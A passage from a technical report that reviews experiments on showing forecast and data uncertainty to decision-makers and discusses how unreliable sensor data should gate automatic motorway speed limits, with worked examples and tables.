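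But people can match these figures without forming any view of the computer. If the computer is right in 13 of 16 trials, a participant who solves all 16 correctly without looking at its advice will agree with it in 13, or 81.25%. If the computer is right in only four, they will agree in four.

The thesis anticipates this objection and replies that participants were not always right. In the third experiment, they gave the correct answer in 84% of trials when the advice was 20% reliable. In principle, they could then have agreed with the computer in as few as 4% of trials, and the actual figure was 24%. That is true, but a simple calculation shows that the results don't require any learning. Suppose participants are right in 95% of trials with correct advice and in 81% of trials with wrong advice, regardless of how often the computer has been wrong before. There are three possible answers,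 so when they make a mistake on a trial with wrong advice, suppose that they pick the computer's wrong answer half the time. Then:

share correct = 0.95r + 0.81(1 − r)

share agreeing = 0.95r + 0.095(1 − r)

Here r is the share of trials in which the advice is right. The 95% and 81% are chosen to fit the scores at the lowest and highest reliability. The table compares the calculation with the experiment's averages.

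| Advice right | Correct, observed | Correct, calculated | Agreement, observed | Agreement, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 84% | 24% | 27% |
| 50% | 86% | 88% | 49% | 52% |
| 80% | 92% | 92% | 78% | 78% |

The calculation assumes that participants never learn anything about the computer, yet its figures come within about three percentage points of the observed ones. The real participants may have learned something, but agreement rates cannot show whether they did.

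The other signs of adaptation are also ambiguous. In the second experiment, students chose their own answer as the final one more often when the computer was unreliable, though the median was 100% in both conditions. When the student's and the computer's answers were identical, either button gave the same result. Identical answers were far more common when the computer was reliable, so students then had more chances to press the computer's button without affecting the result.

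In the third experiment, participants decided faster when the advice was 80% reliable than when it was 50% reliable. They may have come to trust it, or they may have needed less time when the advice confirmed what they already thought, which happened more often in the 80% condition. Morar also removed unusually slow trials, about 12% in the second experiment and 14% in the third, to exclude interruptions. In some of these, participants may have hesitated because something looked wrong.

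The firmer finding is that wrong advice does limited damage when people have the correct data in front of them and time to use them. Operators dealing with a data-sparse region lack correct data. They cannot work out the right speed limit if the speeds on the screen are estimates, and they may agree with the computer only because both rely on the same imputed value.

### How far the results apply to control rooms

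Only three of the participants were traffic managers, and they took part in only the first experiment. Their high scores may reflect experience, since people who work with sensors know that sensors fail. But three students did equally well, so experience may not be necessary. Three managers are also too few to generalize from, and none of them had adjusted ramp lights this way before, because their control room did not yet do so.

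The conditions also made faults easy to find. The first experiment took two to five minutes, and participants were supposed to challenge the advice in three quarters of the trials. Finding faults that often gave them a reason to keep looking. In a control room with good equipment, hours may pass without a fault in the data, and operators get no signal that a new case has begun. The 13 students who missed faulty data might do even worse on a night shift. But a working operator can telephone a colleague or look at a camera, which the students could not do.

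None of the experiments included a reliability flag. After the first experiment, Morar suggested making users acknowledge when panels show different data, but did not test this. For ramp numbers, it would make more sense for the software to do the whole check, since it can keep comparing four numbers every second. Operators could then concentrate on checks that need information the software doesn't have, such as whether a stationary vehicle belongs to a maintenance crew.

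The more recent interviews with control-room staff in Nashville did not test whether anyone could spot a faulty limit. A realistic test would use working operators, long periods of good data and an occasional failed detector whose readings the software replaces with plausible values. Half the operators could see a flag on their screens. The researchers would need to report the trials with failed detectors separately. If one trial in fifty had plausible advice based on faulty data, an operator who handled every other trial correctly and never checked the data would still score 98%.

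## Experiments on showing uncertainty to people who must act

Researchers have tested showing people the uncertainty in forecasts of weather, bus times and aircraft arrivals. Participants in these experiments make the same kind of decision many times. Some see only a predicted value, and others also see how uncertain it is.

### Salting roads on an uncertain forecast

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, used a game in which participants run a road maintenance company. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, details three experiments with this game, apparently from the same series. Each night the player sees a forecast of the lowest temperature and can salt the roads for $1,000. If the player does not salt and the temperature falls to 32°F (freezing) or below, the penalty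 is $6,000. Salting is therefore worth its cost when the chance of freezing is above about 17% (1,000/6,000).

In the first experiment, 304 students played 120 nights each. One group saw only the temperature, for example 35°F. A second group also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage ("20% chance"), and a third saw it as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). A fourth group saw the temperature and whether a computer recommended salting, which it did whenever the chance of freezing was 17% or more.

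The forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F on half of the nights and 6.5°F on the other half. Both halves showed the same temperatures, but a temperature that meant a 10% chance of freezing in the accurate half meant a 26% chance in the inaccurate half. Students who saw only the temperature could not tell these nights apart, just as an operator cannot tell a measured 70 km/h from an imputed one.

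The table covers the 150 students who had the accurate forecasts first. It shows how much more their average decision cost than the best possible one. The last row is calculated from the published cost of perfect decisions.

| What students saw | Extra cost per night, accurate forecasts | Extra cost per night, inaccurate forecasts | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
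| Temperature and frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.2 |
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |
| Nothing (salting every night) | $76 | $0 | – |

Students who saw a probability in either form made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more than those who saw only the temperature. They also responded correctly when the forecasts became less accurate. On nights when salting was right in both halves, they salted 64% of the time with accurate forecasts and 72% with inaccurate ones. Students who saw only the temperature went from 63% to 58%, so they took fewer precautions when the risk was higher.

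But a player who salted every night without reading the forecast would have beaten every group's average. LeClerc attributes the students' gambling to a general tendency to take risks to avoid a certain loss. The payment scheme may also have contributed, because students received $1 in cash for every $1,000 they had left above $24,000, exactly the amount left after salting every night. A student who always salted therefore earned no cash, and one who gambled and ended with less did no worse.

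Constant caution would work less well for motorway speed limits than for salting roads, because drivers soon stop believing a limit that is always low, while salt is equally effective every night.

Users shown a percentage must also decide how high it has to be before they act. Only two of the 155 students who saw a probability described comparing the cost of salting with the penalty. The few who reported a threshold for salting gave an average of about 31% or 27 days in 100, above the correct 17%. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, the percentage group wrongly left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for students who saw only the temperature. An operator who sees a 20% chance of a queue would need to know whether the authority considers that high enough to lower the speed limit.

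Showing a probability had no benefit for the 134 students who saw the inaccurate forecasts first, even after the forecasts improved. They rated their trust in the accurate forecasts at 2.4, compared with 2.9 among students who saw the accurate forecasts first. LeClerc concludes that lost trust could not be regained. Boredom or a shrinking budget may also have contributed, since these students were further into a long game by the time they saw the accurate forecasts. Still, the result is a reason to introduce forecasts on well-equipped roads first.

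Traffic operators face a similar choice between a minor precaution and a possible large loss. But the students were about 19, had no other tasks and learned every morning whether it had frozen, whereas an operator who lowers a speed limit often never finds out whether that was needed.

### Advice with and without the reason for it

LeClerc was surprised that the computer's advice helped so little, because the advice was always the best decision available. In a second experiment, with 169 students, some received a mathematical explanation of the 17% rule and others read why following the advice gives better results in the long run. Neither explanation significantly improved trust or the average cost of decisions. But on nights close to the 17% threshold, advice reduced mistakes from 41% of decisions to 35%, or to 34% with the mathematical explanation.

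The explanations described how the computer worked in general. Students still did not see the chance of freezing on any particular night, so they could not apply the rule themselves or see why the computer recommended salt. A sentence in a manual about how software calculates speed limits would probably help an operator just as little. The experiment did not test explanations that give a reason for the current case, such as "no sensor for 6 km".

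The third experiment, with 178 students, combined the advice with a probability. The average cost was $1,121 a night with the temperature alone, $1,034 with advice and a percentage, and $1,054 with advice and a frequency. LeClerc recommends the combination, but no group in this experiment saw a probability without advice, so the advice may have added nothing. Students who saw both still failed to salt on more than half of the nights just above the threshold.

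People made poor use of correct advice when they could not see the risk behind it, which is a useful finding for a control room. The experiments did not test whether showing a probability helps people reject bad advice, because the computer never gave any.

### Catching a bus with dots, ranges and text

*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) compared ten ways of showing when a bus would arrive. Each of the 408 online participants used one display to make about 40 decisions about when to be at the stop. They earned coins for time spent on something enjoyable, such as watching television, and lost coins for waiting. After each decision they learned whether they had caught the bus.

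One display gave only the most likely arrival time. Three added a sentence with the time after which the bus had a 60%, 85% or 99% chance of coming. Others drew a range, a smooth probability curve, both of these, or a falling curve that showed the chance of still catching the bus. The remaining two were quantile dotplots, which show the possible arrival times as 20 or 50 equally likely dots. With 20 dots, each stands for a 5% chance, so if three dots lie before 8 minutes from now, the bus has a 15% chance of coming before then. A rider who accepts a 10% risk has to be at the stop by the time marked by the third dot.

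Fernandes and colleagues scored each decision by the coins it would earn on average, as a share of the most that any decision could earn. By the end, people shown 50 dots reached 97%, five percentage points more than those shown only the most likely time, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from two to eight points. Their decisions were also more consistent, so fewer were very bad. People shown the falling curve did almost as well, while those shown ranges or the smooth probability curve did worse.

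The sentences with 60% and 99% worked almost as well as the 20 dots, but the sentence with 85% was hardly better than showing no uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people may read 85% as almost certain, and that a single percentage cannot suit every balance of costs. A designer could not have guessed this result, so an authority that wants to show one percentage should test that exact percentage.

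Dots would especially suit the failed detector at km 1. If the tail of the queue is sharp and equally likely to be on either side of the detector, ten dots would lie near 30 km/h and ten near 110. The operator could see that nobody is likely to be driving at the imputed 70 km/h. A range from 30 to 110 km/h covers the same possibilities but suggests that the middle is the best guess. However, drawing the dots this way would require an estimate with two separate likely speeds, which the models that output a single standard deviation cannot express.

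The session took ten minutes on average, including the questionnaires, so participants made each decision in less than 15 seconds. This time pressure makes the result more relevant to a control room than results from an unhurried experiment. But participants were looking at one bus, so the study gives no reason to expect that operators could read dotplots for dozens of road sections at once. In pilot tests, performance took about 30 rounds with feedback to level off. Operators could get such practice on archived days, for which the software can show what the traffic did next.

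### Planning aircraft arrivals

Air traffic control is a more demanding test, because planners there must decide the order and times at which aircraft land. *Arrival Management Support in the Presence of Prediction Uncertainty* (Tielrooij, 2022, dissertation, Delft University of Technology) examines whether they could do this earlier if they saw how uncertain each arrival time is. A landing slot lasts a little over a minute. Twenty minutes before arrival, the error in a good prediction has a standard deviation of about 30 seconds, but for an aircraft still on the ground it can be 15 minutes.

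Tielrooij extended the timeline that planners already use. It showed a curve of probable arrival times for each aircraft instead of a single time. For each moment, the software calculated the chance that each aircraft would need the runway and added up these chances to show expected demand. A line marked the runway's capacity, and another indicator showed the estimated time needed to clear any excess by delaying aircraft.

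Expected demand is hard to interpret because a planner who sees that it equals capacity cannot tell whether there will be a conflict. Suppose ten aircraft are each equally likely to arrive at any time in the same 15 minutes, and each needs the runway for 90 seconds. At a given moment, each has a 10% chance of needing it, so expected demand is 1, exactly the capacity of one runway. But there is a 26% chance that two or more need it at that moment, and a 35% chance that none does.

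Two experiments with a single runway and one with several runways found no advantage in showing the uncertainty. Participants said they had difficulty understanding it. Tielrooij thinks the problem is more fundamental than how the uncertainty was drawn. Instead of imagining one way the situation will develop, a planner who is shown uncertainty has to imagine several and how likely each one is.

The first experiment had only 16 participants, all staff, students or former students of aerospace engineering. That sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, and professional arrival planners might have done better. But the task resembled control-room work more than salting roads or catching a bus does, because each change to one aircraft affected the others. Operators who set speed limits along a motorway face the same difficulty.

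In an earlier trial of the display, the delay indicator reduced the number of changes participants made, while the uncertainty curves made no noticeable difference. People may find it easier to use a consequence than a probability distribution. The dissertation ends with a related idea, a "stable sequence horizon", the time within which aircraft are unlikely to change places in the queue. For traffic forecasts, the equivalent might be a line on the screen that reads "usable for the next 12 minutes". Such a line would have been easy to understand in the Utrecht trial, where controllers considered only the first 15 minutes of the forecast good enough.

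### When the stated confidence is wrong

In the salting and bus experiments, the stated uncertainty was correct because the researchers generated the temperatures and bus arrivals from the same probabilities they showed participants. Traffic software's uncertainty estimates may be wrong, and they are most doubtful where there are few sensors to check them.

In the salting game, false confidence in a forecast costs money only when it changes the decision. Suppose the screen shows a 10% chance of freezing when the true chance is 30%. A student who follows the 17% rule does not salt and can expect to pay 0.3 × $6,000 = $1,800 instead of $1,000 for salt. If the screen shows 30% and the true chance is 10%, the student pays $1,000 for salt when the expected penalty is only $600. In both cases, the student uses the number correctly but makes the wrong decision. If the screen shows 30% and the true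 chance is 60%, the student loses nothing, because salting is right either way.

Calibration therefore matters most near the probability at which a decision changes. If an authority lowers the speed limit when the chance of a queue reaches 20%, it should check how often queues follow forecasts of 10%, 20% and 30%, because good calibration at 80% would help little with that decision. It should check roads with and without working sensors separately.

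A test of confidence displays should also count separately how often people follow right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Suppose that software gives 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and that operators accept 80% of each kind. They accept 72 right recommendations and reject two wrong ones, so 74% of their decisions are correct. If the screen then labels every recommendation "high confidence" and operators accept 95% of each kind, 86% of their decisions are correct. The score rises even though the label contains no information and operators now reject only one in twenty wrong recommendations, down from one in five.

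### What people do with a warning about the data

All the experiments so far concern confidence in the prediction, not how well the data support it. There is much less evidence on what people do when they learn that the data behind a forecast are weak.

*Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiments closest to this report's topic. The researchers adapted the salting game so that participants used forecasts of cold nights to decide on aid for alpaca farmers in Peru. Participants saw a dotplot of possible temperatures and, in some conditions, a rating of how confident the forecaster was in the forecast. They became more cautious when the dots were more spread out and when the forecaster's confidence was low. People can evidently take in both kinds of information at once, and the researchers recommend showing both.

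This is encouraging, but a forecaster's opinion differs from a count of working sensors, and more caution does not always lead to a better decision. If the forecaster has already widened the spread to allow for poor data, a user who also sees a low rating may count the same problem twice. A traffic display should therefore show whether its error range already allows for missing sensors. An operator's best response to weak data is often to look at a camera, an option the alpaca task did not include.

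Operators at a Swedish paper mill have described what they would want to know about AI predictions of pulp bleaching. Ljungberg and Kjellberg (2026) interviewed and observed them for *Designing for Uncertainty in AI*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology on how to show the uncertainty of these predictions. An earlier industry project had visualized this uncertainty, but operators had found the visualizations hard to interpret.

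Ljungberg and Kjellberg found that operators deal with uncertainty mostly through experience and established rules. To trust a prediction, operators needed an explanation, some context and a record of the accuracy of past predictions. The resulting prototype has a separate view for past accuracy and shows more information when the user points at an item. The Utrecht staff who would have liked daily accuracy reports had a similar wish.

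The thesis also concludes that good communication of uncertainty supports appropriate reliance on AI. It bases this on interviews, sessions in which people thought aloud while using the prototype, and a questionnaire on acceptance. These methods can show what operators understand and like, but they do not measure whether operators reject a wrong prediction. The requests probably carry over to traffic control better than the claim about reliance, since both jobs involve supervising automatic equipment through screens. But a traffic operator may have less time to read an explanation when a queue is growing.

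### Comparing the forms

The table applies six forms of display to the failed detector at km 1.

| Form | Possible display at km 1 | Evidence from the experiments | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 50% chance of a queue | Improved salting decisions; mixed results for buses | The operator must know at what percentage to act |
| Range | 30 to 110 km/h | Worse than dots for buses | Suggests that 70 km/h is likely |
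| Dots | Ten near 30 km/h, ten near 110 | Best results for buses | Needs space and practice |
| Category | Low confidence | A similar rating made people more cautious | People interpret the words differently |
| Faded colour | Paler road on the map | No comparison in these experiments | May look like a different speed |
| Plain reason | No reading at km 1 since 14:05 | Mill operators wanted explanations; no test of decisions | Does not show how wrong the speed may be |

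Whether a probability appears as a percentage or a frequency seems to matter little when the user needs only one number. Students in the road-salting experiment had a single figure and did about equally well with either form. But Padilla and colleagues cite a study in which gynaecologists had to combine three figures to judge a patient's chance of breast cancer. Only 21% got it right from percentages, compared with 87% after they learned to convert the percentages to frequencies.

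Ranges are familiar, but even trained people misread them. Fernandes and colleagues mention that when a weather forecast gives a range for the daytime high, some readers take the lower end to be the night-time low. A traffic operator could similarly read "50 to 90 km/h" as the speeds of the slowest and fastest drivers, when the range describes uncertainty about the average speed.

A category is quick to read, but it needs one fixed definition. An INRIX score of 20, for example, means historical data in one document and a blend in another. Words such as "low" and "medium" are even more open to interpretation than a number.

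*Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* (Chung and Wark, 2016), a review for the Australian defence department, lists faded colour, blurring and texture as ways to show uncertainty. According to the review, most work on such techniques shows that they are technically possible, but there has been little systematic evaluation of whether they help. On a traffic map, colour already stands for speed, so a faded red could look like lighter congestion. Fading also makes the least certain roads the least noticeable. Hatching or a broken line would avoid both problems, but would also need testing.

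A plain reason is the only one of these forms that suggests what to do next. "No reading since 14:05" prompts the operator to check the camera and report a fault. "50% chance of a queue" could describe a road with perfect sensors and unpredictable traffic, where a technician would find nothing to repair. But a reason cannot replace an estimate of the error, because traffic may be very steady on a road with no sensor for 6 km and less steady on one with a sensor every 500 metres.

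### Does more information overload operators?

Control rooms are busy, so a display that slows operators down could do more harm than good. The studies that Chung and Wark review partly support this concern. Inexperienced users took significantly longer to decide when the information was uncertain, while experienced users did not. Showing the uncertainty improved decisions in relatively easy tasks but not in difficult ones, which fits the contrast between bus riders and arrival planners. In one target-identification task, a symbol for uncertainty worked better alone than with a written confidence value. Animated displays were generally less effective than static ones.

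These results are evidence against adding everything at once. They do not support leaving uncertainty out, since the detailed 50-dot display gave the best results in a task with less than 15 seconds per decision. Asking operators which version they prefer is also not enough. Chung and Wark report that people's preferences do not necessarily match their performance, and participants in one of Morar's experiments preferred the newer screen although they answered no more accurately with it.

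The number of warnings matters as much as their form. In Dallas–Fort Worth, a map that flagged every link more than a mile from a detector would permanently mark nearly two thirds of the network. Operators would soon ignore the flags, including one that appeared when a detector failed beside a growing queue.

One way to avoid this is to show permanent gaps differently from new faults. Roads that never had a sensor could have a fixed, unobtrusive line style, like unpaved roads on a paper map. When a detector stops reporting, the display could show a mark and a short reason, and the operator could select the road to see dots or past accuracy. The mark should be more prominent where the software is about to change a speed limit than on an empty road at night.

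## When weak data should stop an automatic speed limit

A mark on the map helps only if an operator sees it in time. In Nashville, software chooses new speed limits every 30 seconds, too often for anyone to check the data first. Such software needs a gate, a rule that allows, limits or blocks an automatic action according to a reliability flag. A strict gate keeps speed limits based on false data off the signs, but also blocks some warnings that drivers need.

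### Turning a flag into a gate

A flag that only separates high from low confidence is too coarse for this purpose, because a detector that has gone silent calls for a different response from one that reports false speeds. A gate could work with four flags:

| Flag | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Measured | A working detector, or enough vehicles, reported from this place in the last minute |
| Supported estimate | No reading here, but recent readings nearby on both sides |
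| Unsupported estimate | The value comes from past traffic or distant sensors |
| Suspect | There is a reading, but it fails a test for faults |

Roadside equipment already collects some of this information. *Roadway Variable Speed Limits Functional Area*, part of Ohio's specifications for traffic technology, requires equipment that sets speed limits automatically to report its operational status. A similar specification, *Roadway Speed Monitoring and Warning Functional Area*, requires speed-warning equipment to send data on sensor faults to the control centre for repair. For a gate to work, the program that chooses the limit needs the same data immediately, because the sign may change long before a technician arrives.

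Some faults are visible in a single reading. *Incident Detection Optimization and Data Quality Control* (Quiroga, Hamad and Park, 2005) examined 3.4 billion detector readings from San Antonio's freeways, each covering one lane for 20 seconds. About 3.7% were abnormal, for example showing a positive speed when no vehicle had passed. Its recommended rules also distinguish a missing reading from a reading of no traffic. One of the city's two types of roadside controller sent nothing when no vehicle passed, so a missing reading could mean a broken detector or an empty road.

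A stuck detector produces readings that look normal one at a time, so a test has to compare several. One method that Lu and colleagues review calculates how likely a run of identical vehicle counts is. If an average of μ vehicles pass in 30 seconds, independently of each other, the probability of counting exactly y is:

p(y) = μ^y e^(−μ) / y!

With an average count of 10, the probability of counting exactly 10 is 0.125 once and 0.125⁴, or 0.0002, four times in a row. This is below the method's limit of 0.0005, so a detector stuck at 10 becomes suspect after two minutes. But if traffic stayed at this level, a healthy detector would also repeat some count four times in a row about three times a day, so a gate should not ignore a detector for hours on this evidence alone.

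Other tests are too slow for speed limits. PeMS, the Californian archive, calculates how varied a detector's readings were, using a measure called entropy:

E = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of readings with the value x. A detector that reports the same value all day has an entropy of zero. Lu and colleagues consider the archive's tests reliable for large or lasting problems, but the tests produce only one result per day. A detector that was stuck for an hour in the evening peak may pass because its other readings varied. Software at the Berkeley Highway Lab, a heavily monitored stretch of Interstate 80, flags a loop when its signal has not changed for 15 minutes. In that time, a queue growing at 15 km/h gets almost 4 km longer.

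### How likely a queue has to be

Suppose that a needless reduction of the speed limit costs F and a missed queue costs M. If the probability of a queue is p, lowering the limit has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because the reduction is needless whenever there is no queue. Leaving the limit alone has an expected cost of pM. Lowering it is the better choice when:

(1 − p)F < pM, or p > F / (F + M)

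If a missed queue is 20 times as bad as a needless reduction (F = 1, M = 20), the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. The software should then lower the limit even when the chance of a queue is only 10%.

But F can grow over time, as drivers who see needless limits learn to ignore the signs. If this raises F to 5, the threshold becomes 5/25, or 20%. M should include only the harm that a lower limit would prevent. If half the harm would happen anyway because drivers don't slow down, M falls from 20 to 10, and with F at 1 the threshold rises to 1/11, or 9.1%.

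The tail of the queue is equally likely to be on either side of the failed detector at km 1, so the probability of a queue at the detector is 50%. The data support is poor, but 50% is far above both 4.8% and 20%, so the limit should come down. A gate that blocked every low-confidence action would block this reduction, so low confidence in a speed is not enough reason to leave the limit high.

The same reasoning applies to false reports. Where queues are rare, most queue reports can be false, as with the stopped-vehicle radar. If only one report in three is real, acting on the report is still right at either threshold, even though two out of three speed reductions would be needless. If the authority finds that many needless reductions unacceptable, its real F is higher than 5, or it needs a better detector.

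The formula fails when no data from the road supports the probability. Suppose a road has no working detector for 10 km, and the model gives a 2% chance of a queue because queues were present 2% of the time on the roads in its training data. This is below the 4.8% threshold, so the system doesn't lower the speed limit. But the model would still give 2% five minutes after a crash. If the 2% came from years of measurements on this road, it would at least be a sound average, and leaving the limit alone would usually be right. If it comes from other roads, the true average here could be 0.5%, which would justify leaving the limit alone, or 10%, which would justify lowering it.

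A dissimilarity index can reveal some of these cases, and the distance to the nearest working detector others. The authority needs to choose in advance how the gate will respond to them, because the software has no sound probability to put into the formula.

### Six responses at the tail of a queue

The failed detector also illustrates the downside of each response. Suppose every sign lowers the limit from 110 to 80 km/h when the next detector downstream reads less than 50 km/h, so the sign at km 0 depends on the detector at km 1. The queue reaches km 2 at 17:00 and grows upstream at 15 km/h, so it reaches km 1 at 17:04 and km 0 at 17:08. The road carries 3,000 vehicles an hour, or 50 a minute.

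If the detector were working, the sign at km 0 would change at 17:04. With the detector down and no gate, the software fills in a speed of 70 km/h at km 1, and the sign stays at 110 until the queue reaches km 0 at 17:08. In those four minutes, 200 drivers pass the sign without a warning and meet the queue within a kilometre.

| Response | Sign at km 0 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Act only on measured values at km 1 | Does not change | 200 drivers get no warning |
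| Wait until km 0 also shows a queue | Changes at 17:08 | 200 drivers get no warning |
| Hold the current limit | Stays at 110 km/h | 200 drivers get no warning |
| Use a simpler rule: follow the next working detector | Changes at 17:00 | 200 drivers slow down earlier than necessary |
| Show an advisory message | Message from 17:00 | 200 drivers get only a weak warning |
| Ask the operator to confirm | Changes when the operator answers | None until 17:04, then 50 unwarned drivers a minute |

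Acting only on measured values keeps the false 70 km/h out of the calculation, but drivers are no better off than without a gate because nothing replaces the blocked number. Using only measured values makes more sense for raising a limit. If a sign already shows 80 km/h, software should not return it to 110 km/h on the basis of an imputed speed.

Waiting for a second reading from the same detector takes less time than waiting for a second detector. If a detector reports every 30 seconds, waiting for one more reading leaves 25 drivers without a warning. The second reading filters out a single odd value, but doesn't catch a stuck detector, which repeats the same value. Waiting for the upstream detector to register the queue too would catch a stuck detector, but here that means waiting until the queue has covered the whole kilometre.

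San Antonio's system averaged speeds over two minutes before raising an alarm, so in effect it waited for more readings. Quiroga and colleagues found that this delayed detection by one to two minutes. In simulations with archived data, raising the alarm threshold from 25 to 35 mph cut the average detection time by 30%, from about 4.3 minutes to 3, and produced only 10% more alarms. An authority that wants to wait for confirmation could recover some of the lost time by raising its threshold.

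Holding the current limit suits gaps of a minute or so. In a longer gap, the effect depends on which limit the sign was showing when the data stopped. A limit held at 110 gives drivers no warning, and one held at 80 could stay up all night on an empty road. A hold therefore needs an expiry time and a rule for what the sign shows next.

The simpler rule in the table ignores km 1 and uses the measured queue at km 2. It warns everyone, but 200 drivers slow down before the queue has reached km 1. Driving the kilometre at 80 instead of 110 km/h takes each of them 12 seconds longer, or 41 minutes in total. That delay is worth accepting for most values an authority might place on avoiding a collision. The rule becomes harder to justify if the queue stays at km 2, because each further hour delays 3,000 drivers by about ten hours in total.

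An advisory message is an option between doing nothing and lowering the limit. Suppose that lowering the limit needlessly does 5 units of harm (F), and that doing nothing when there is a queue does 20 (M). Suppose also that a needless message does 1 unit of harm, and that a message prevents 6 of the 20 units when there is a queue. The message is then better than doing nothing when the probability of a queue exceeds 1 / (1 + 6), or 14%. Compared with the message, lowering the limit does 4 more units of harm when there is no queue and prevents 14 more when there is one, so it is better above 4 / (4 + 14), or 22%. The message is therefore the best choice only between 14% and 22%. At km 1, where the probability is 50%, lowering the limit is better.

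Operators can settle the question by looking at a camera, but only if they have time. In this example, the queue at km 2 gives them four minutes' notice. That may be enough on a calm evening, though operators in England often needed more than 90 seconds to classify a radar alert. In San Antonio, software raised about ten false alarms an hour, and only 2.3% of all alarms matched a recorded incident. Many of the others were probably ordinary congestion, which would justify a lower limit even without an incident. But operators who have to approve every alarm at that rate will soon approve or reject them by habit.

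Lowering the limit before asking the operator is safer, because a slow reply then can't delay a limit that drivers need, though it may keep an unnecessary one in place longer. If the reading at km 1 is lost, the software could hold the limit there for a minute in case it returns, then follow the detector at km 2. If that detector shows a queue, the software would immediately lower the limit at km 0 and send the operator a camera image to check.

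### The Dutch field test

SPECIALIST, the algorithm from the A12 field test, lowers speed limits upstream of a moving jam so that fewer vehicles flow into it. *Improving moving jam detection performance with V2I communication* (Netten, Hegyi and colleagues, 2013) reports that in the test the algorithm triggered several times a day, resolved 77% of the moving jams it responded to, and saved an average of 35 vehicle-hours of delay.

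The wording suggests that the 77% excludes the half of activations that He and colleagues attribute to other types of jam. If so, only about four in ten of all activations dissolved a jam. The 77% would then measure how well the speed limits work on the right type of jam, and a gate would mainly have to deal with the other half of activations.

The loops were 500 metres apart and reported every ten seconds. They could not detect a jam that formed between them until it reached one, and the first reading did not show the jam's length or speed accurately. As a result, the algorithm sometimes acted late. At other times it took no action because it calculated that the jam could not dissolve on the stretch of road available. Late data can therefore cause the system to leave alone a jam that it could have resolved.

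Netten and colleagues then simulated a 20 km motorway to see how much better data would help. They created a jam by stopping traffic on 300 metres of road, and compared loops alone with loops plus position and speed reports from some vehicles. When 1% of vehicles reported, the average detection delay fell by a minute and a half, to 40 seconds. With 25% it was 30 seconds, and the estimated position of the jam's tail was about 200 metres more accurate. Cameras that tracked every vehicle did at least as well. The worst cases also improved greatly, which matters because a gate has to allow for the occasional very late detection.

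With earlier detection, the lower speed limits also covered a shorter stretch of road and lasted for less time. Part of that gain may come from tuning, because the researchers adjusted the algorithm separately for each data set.

Every run contained a real jam, so the simulation could not show how the system handles a false one. For each short piece of road, the software used the most accurate type of data available: cameras first, then vehicle reports, then loops. This is sensible when every source works, but if a camera system froze on an image of free-flowing traffic, its data would replace correct readings from the loops. A gate should check that a source is working before ranking it by accuracy.

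### Controllers that lose their sensors

Simulations of traffic lights offer some evidence on falling back to a simpler rule. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019) trained a controller for one junction using the queue length in each lane. The average travel time was 202 seconds with this controller when its sensors worked, compared with 300 seconds with conventional lights that respond to traffic and 341 seconds with a fixed timetable.

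The researchers then made each sensor fail about 16% of the time and report a queue of zero whenever it failed. A controller trained without sensor failures became very unreliable. Even when training included failures, the results depended on dropout, which switches off random parts of the neural network during training so that it learns not to rely on any single input.

| Failures | Travel time without dropout | Travel time with dropout |
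|---|---|---|
| Short, single sensors | 315 s | 222 s |
| Short, all sensors for a traffic stream | 355 s | 286 s |
| Long, single sensors | 259 s | 233 s |
| Long, all sensors for a traffic stream | 437 s | 281 s |

Rodrigues and Azevedo conclude that their approach still beats both conventional methods. This holds for the versions with dropout, but two of the four versions without it did worse than the timetable. Single failures did less damage partly because the controller used the longest queue among the lanes of each traffic stream, so a zero from one failed sensor had no effect if another lane reported a queue. Speed-limit software could similarly use the slowest of several nearby readings, but it would then always act on a detector that falsely reports a queue.

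Shi, Devailly and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control*, tested three learned controllers on simulated road networks from Luxembourg and Manhattan. They had trained the controllers on small artificial networks with no missing data. In the tests, the controllers received the correct lane for every vehicle, but zeros for the speed and position of 20%, 40% or 60% of vehicles. The table gives travel times in the paper's own units.

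| Controller | Luxembourg, 20% missing | 40% | 60% | Manhattan, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable | 621 | 621 | 621 | 1,872 |
| GNN-TSC | 534 | 651 | 722 | 1,347 |
| IGRL | 527 | 592 | 683 | 1,260 |
| RGLight (the researchers' own) | 468 | 536 | 573 | 1,089 |

A timetable uses no data, so missing data cannot make it worse. In Luxembourg, it gave shorter travel times than GNN-TSC once about 35% of the data was missing, and shorter times than IGRL at about 46%, assuming travel times rise in a straight line between the tested values. In Manhattan, it never matched either controller. An authority therefore cannot copy its threshold for switching to a timetable from another city or another controller.

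The fallback rule also needs to be tested. In Luxembourg, a simple rule that switches the lights when more vehicles are standing than moving scored 781, worse than the timetable and all three learned controllers. For speed limits, the closest equivalent is the timetable that drew complaints on the M25 in 1995. These studies measured delay, but the main purpose of a queue warning is to prevent collisions.

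### Roads where the gate is always closed

A gate that blocks automatic speed limits when data is weak will remove protection most often where sensors are fewest. It will rarely block limits on a busy urban motorway with a detector every 500 metres, but a rural road with a few old loops may lose its warnings for days. Drivers there may also need automatic warnings most, because nobody is watching the road on camera.

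Data can also go missing during incidents. Across 53 incidents in San Antonio, Quiroga and colleagues found that 64% of the expected readings arrived, compared with 78% at other times. They suspect that roadside software rejected readings from erratic traffic. Another likely reason is that some controllers sent nothing when no vehicle passed, as may happen in a standing queue or just beyond a blocked lane. In either case, a gate that withholds the automatic speed limit whenever data are missing would fail to set one more often during incidents than on an ordinary day.

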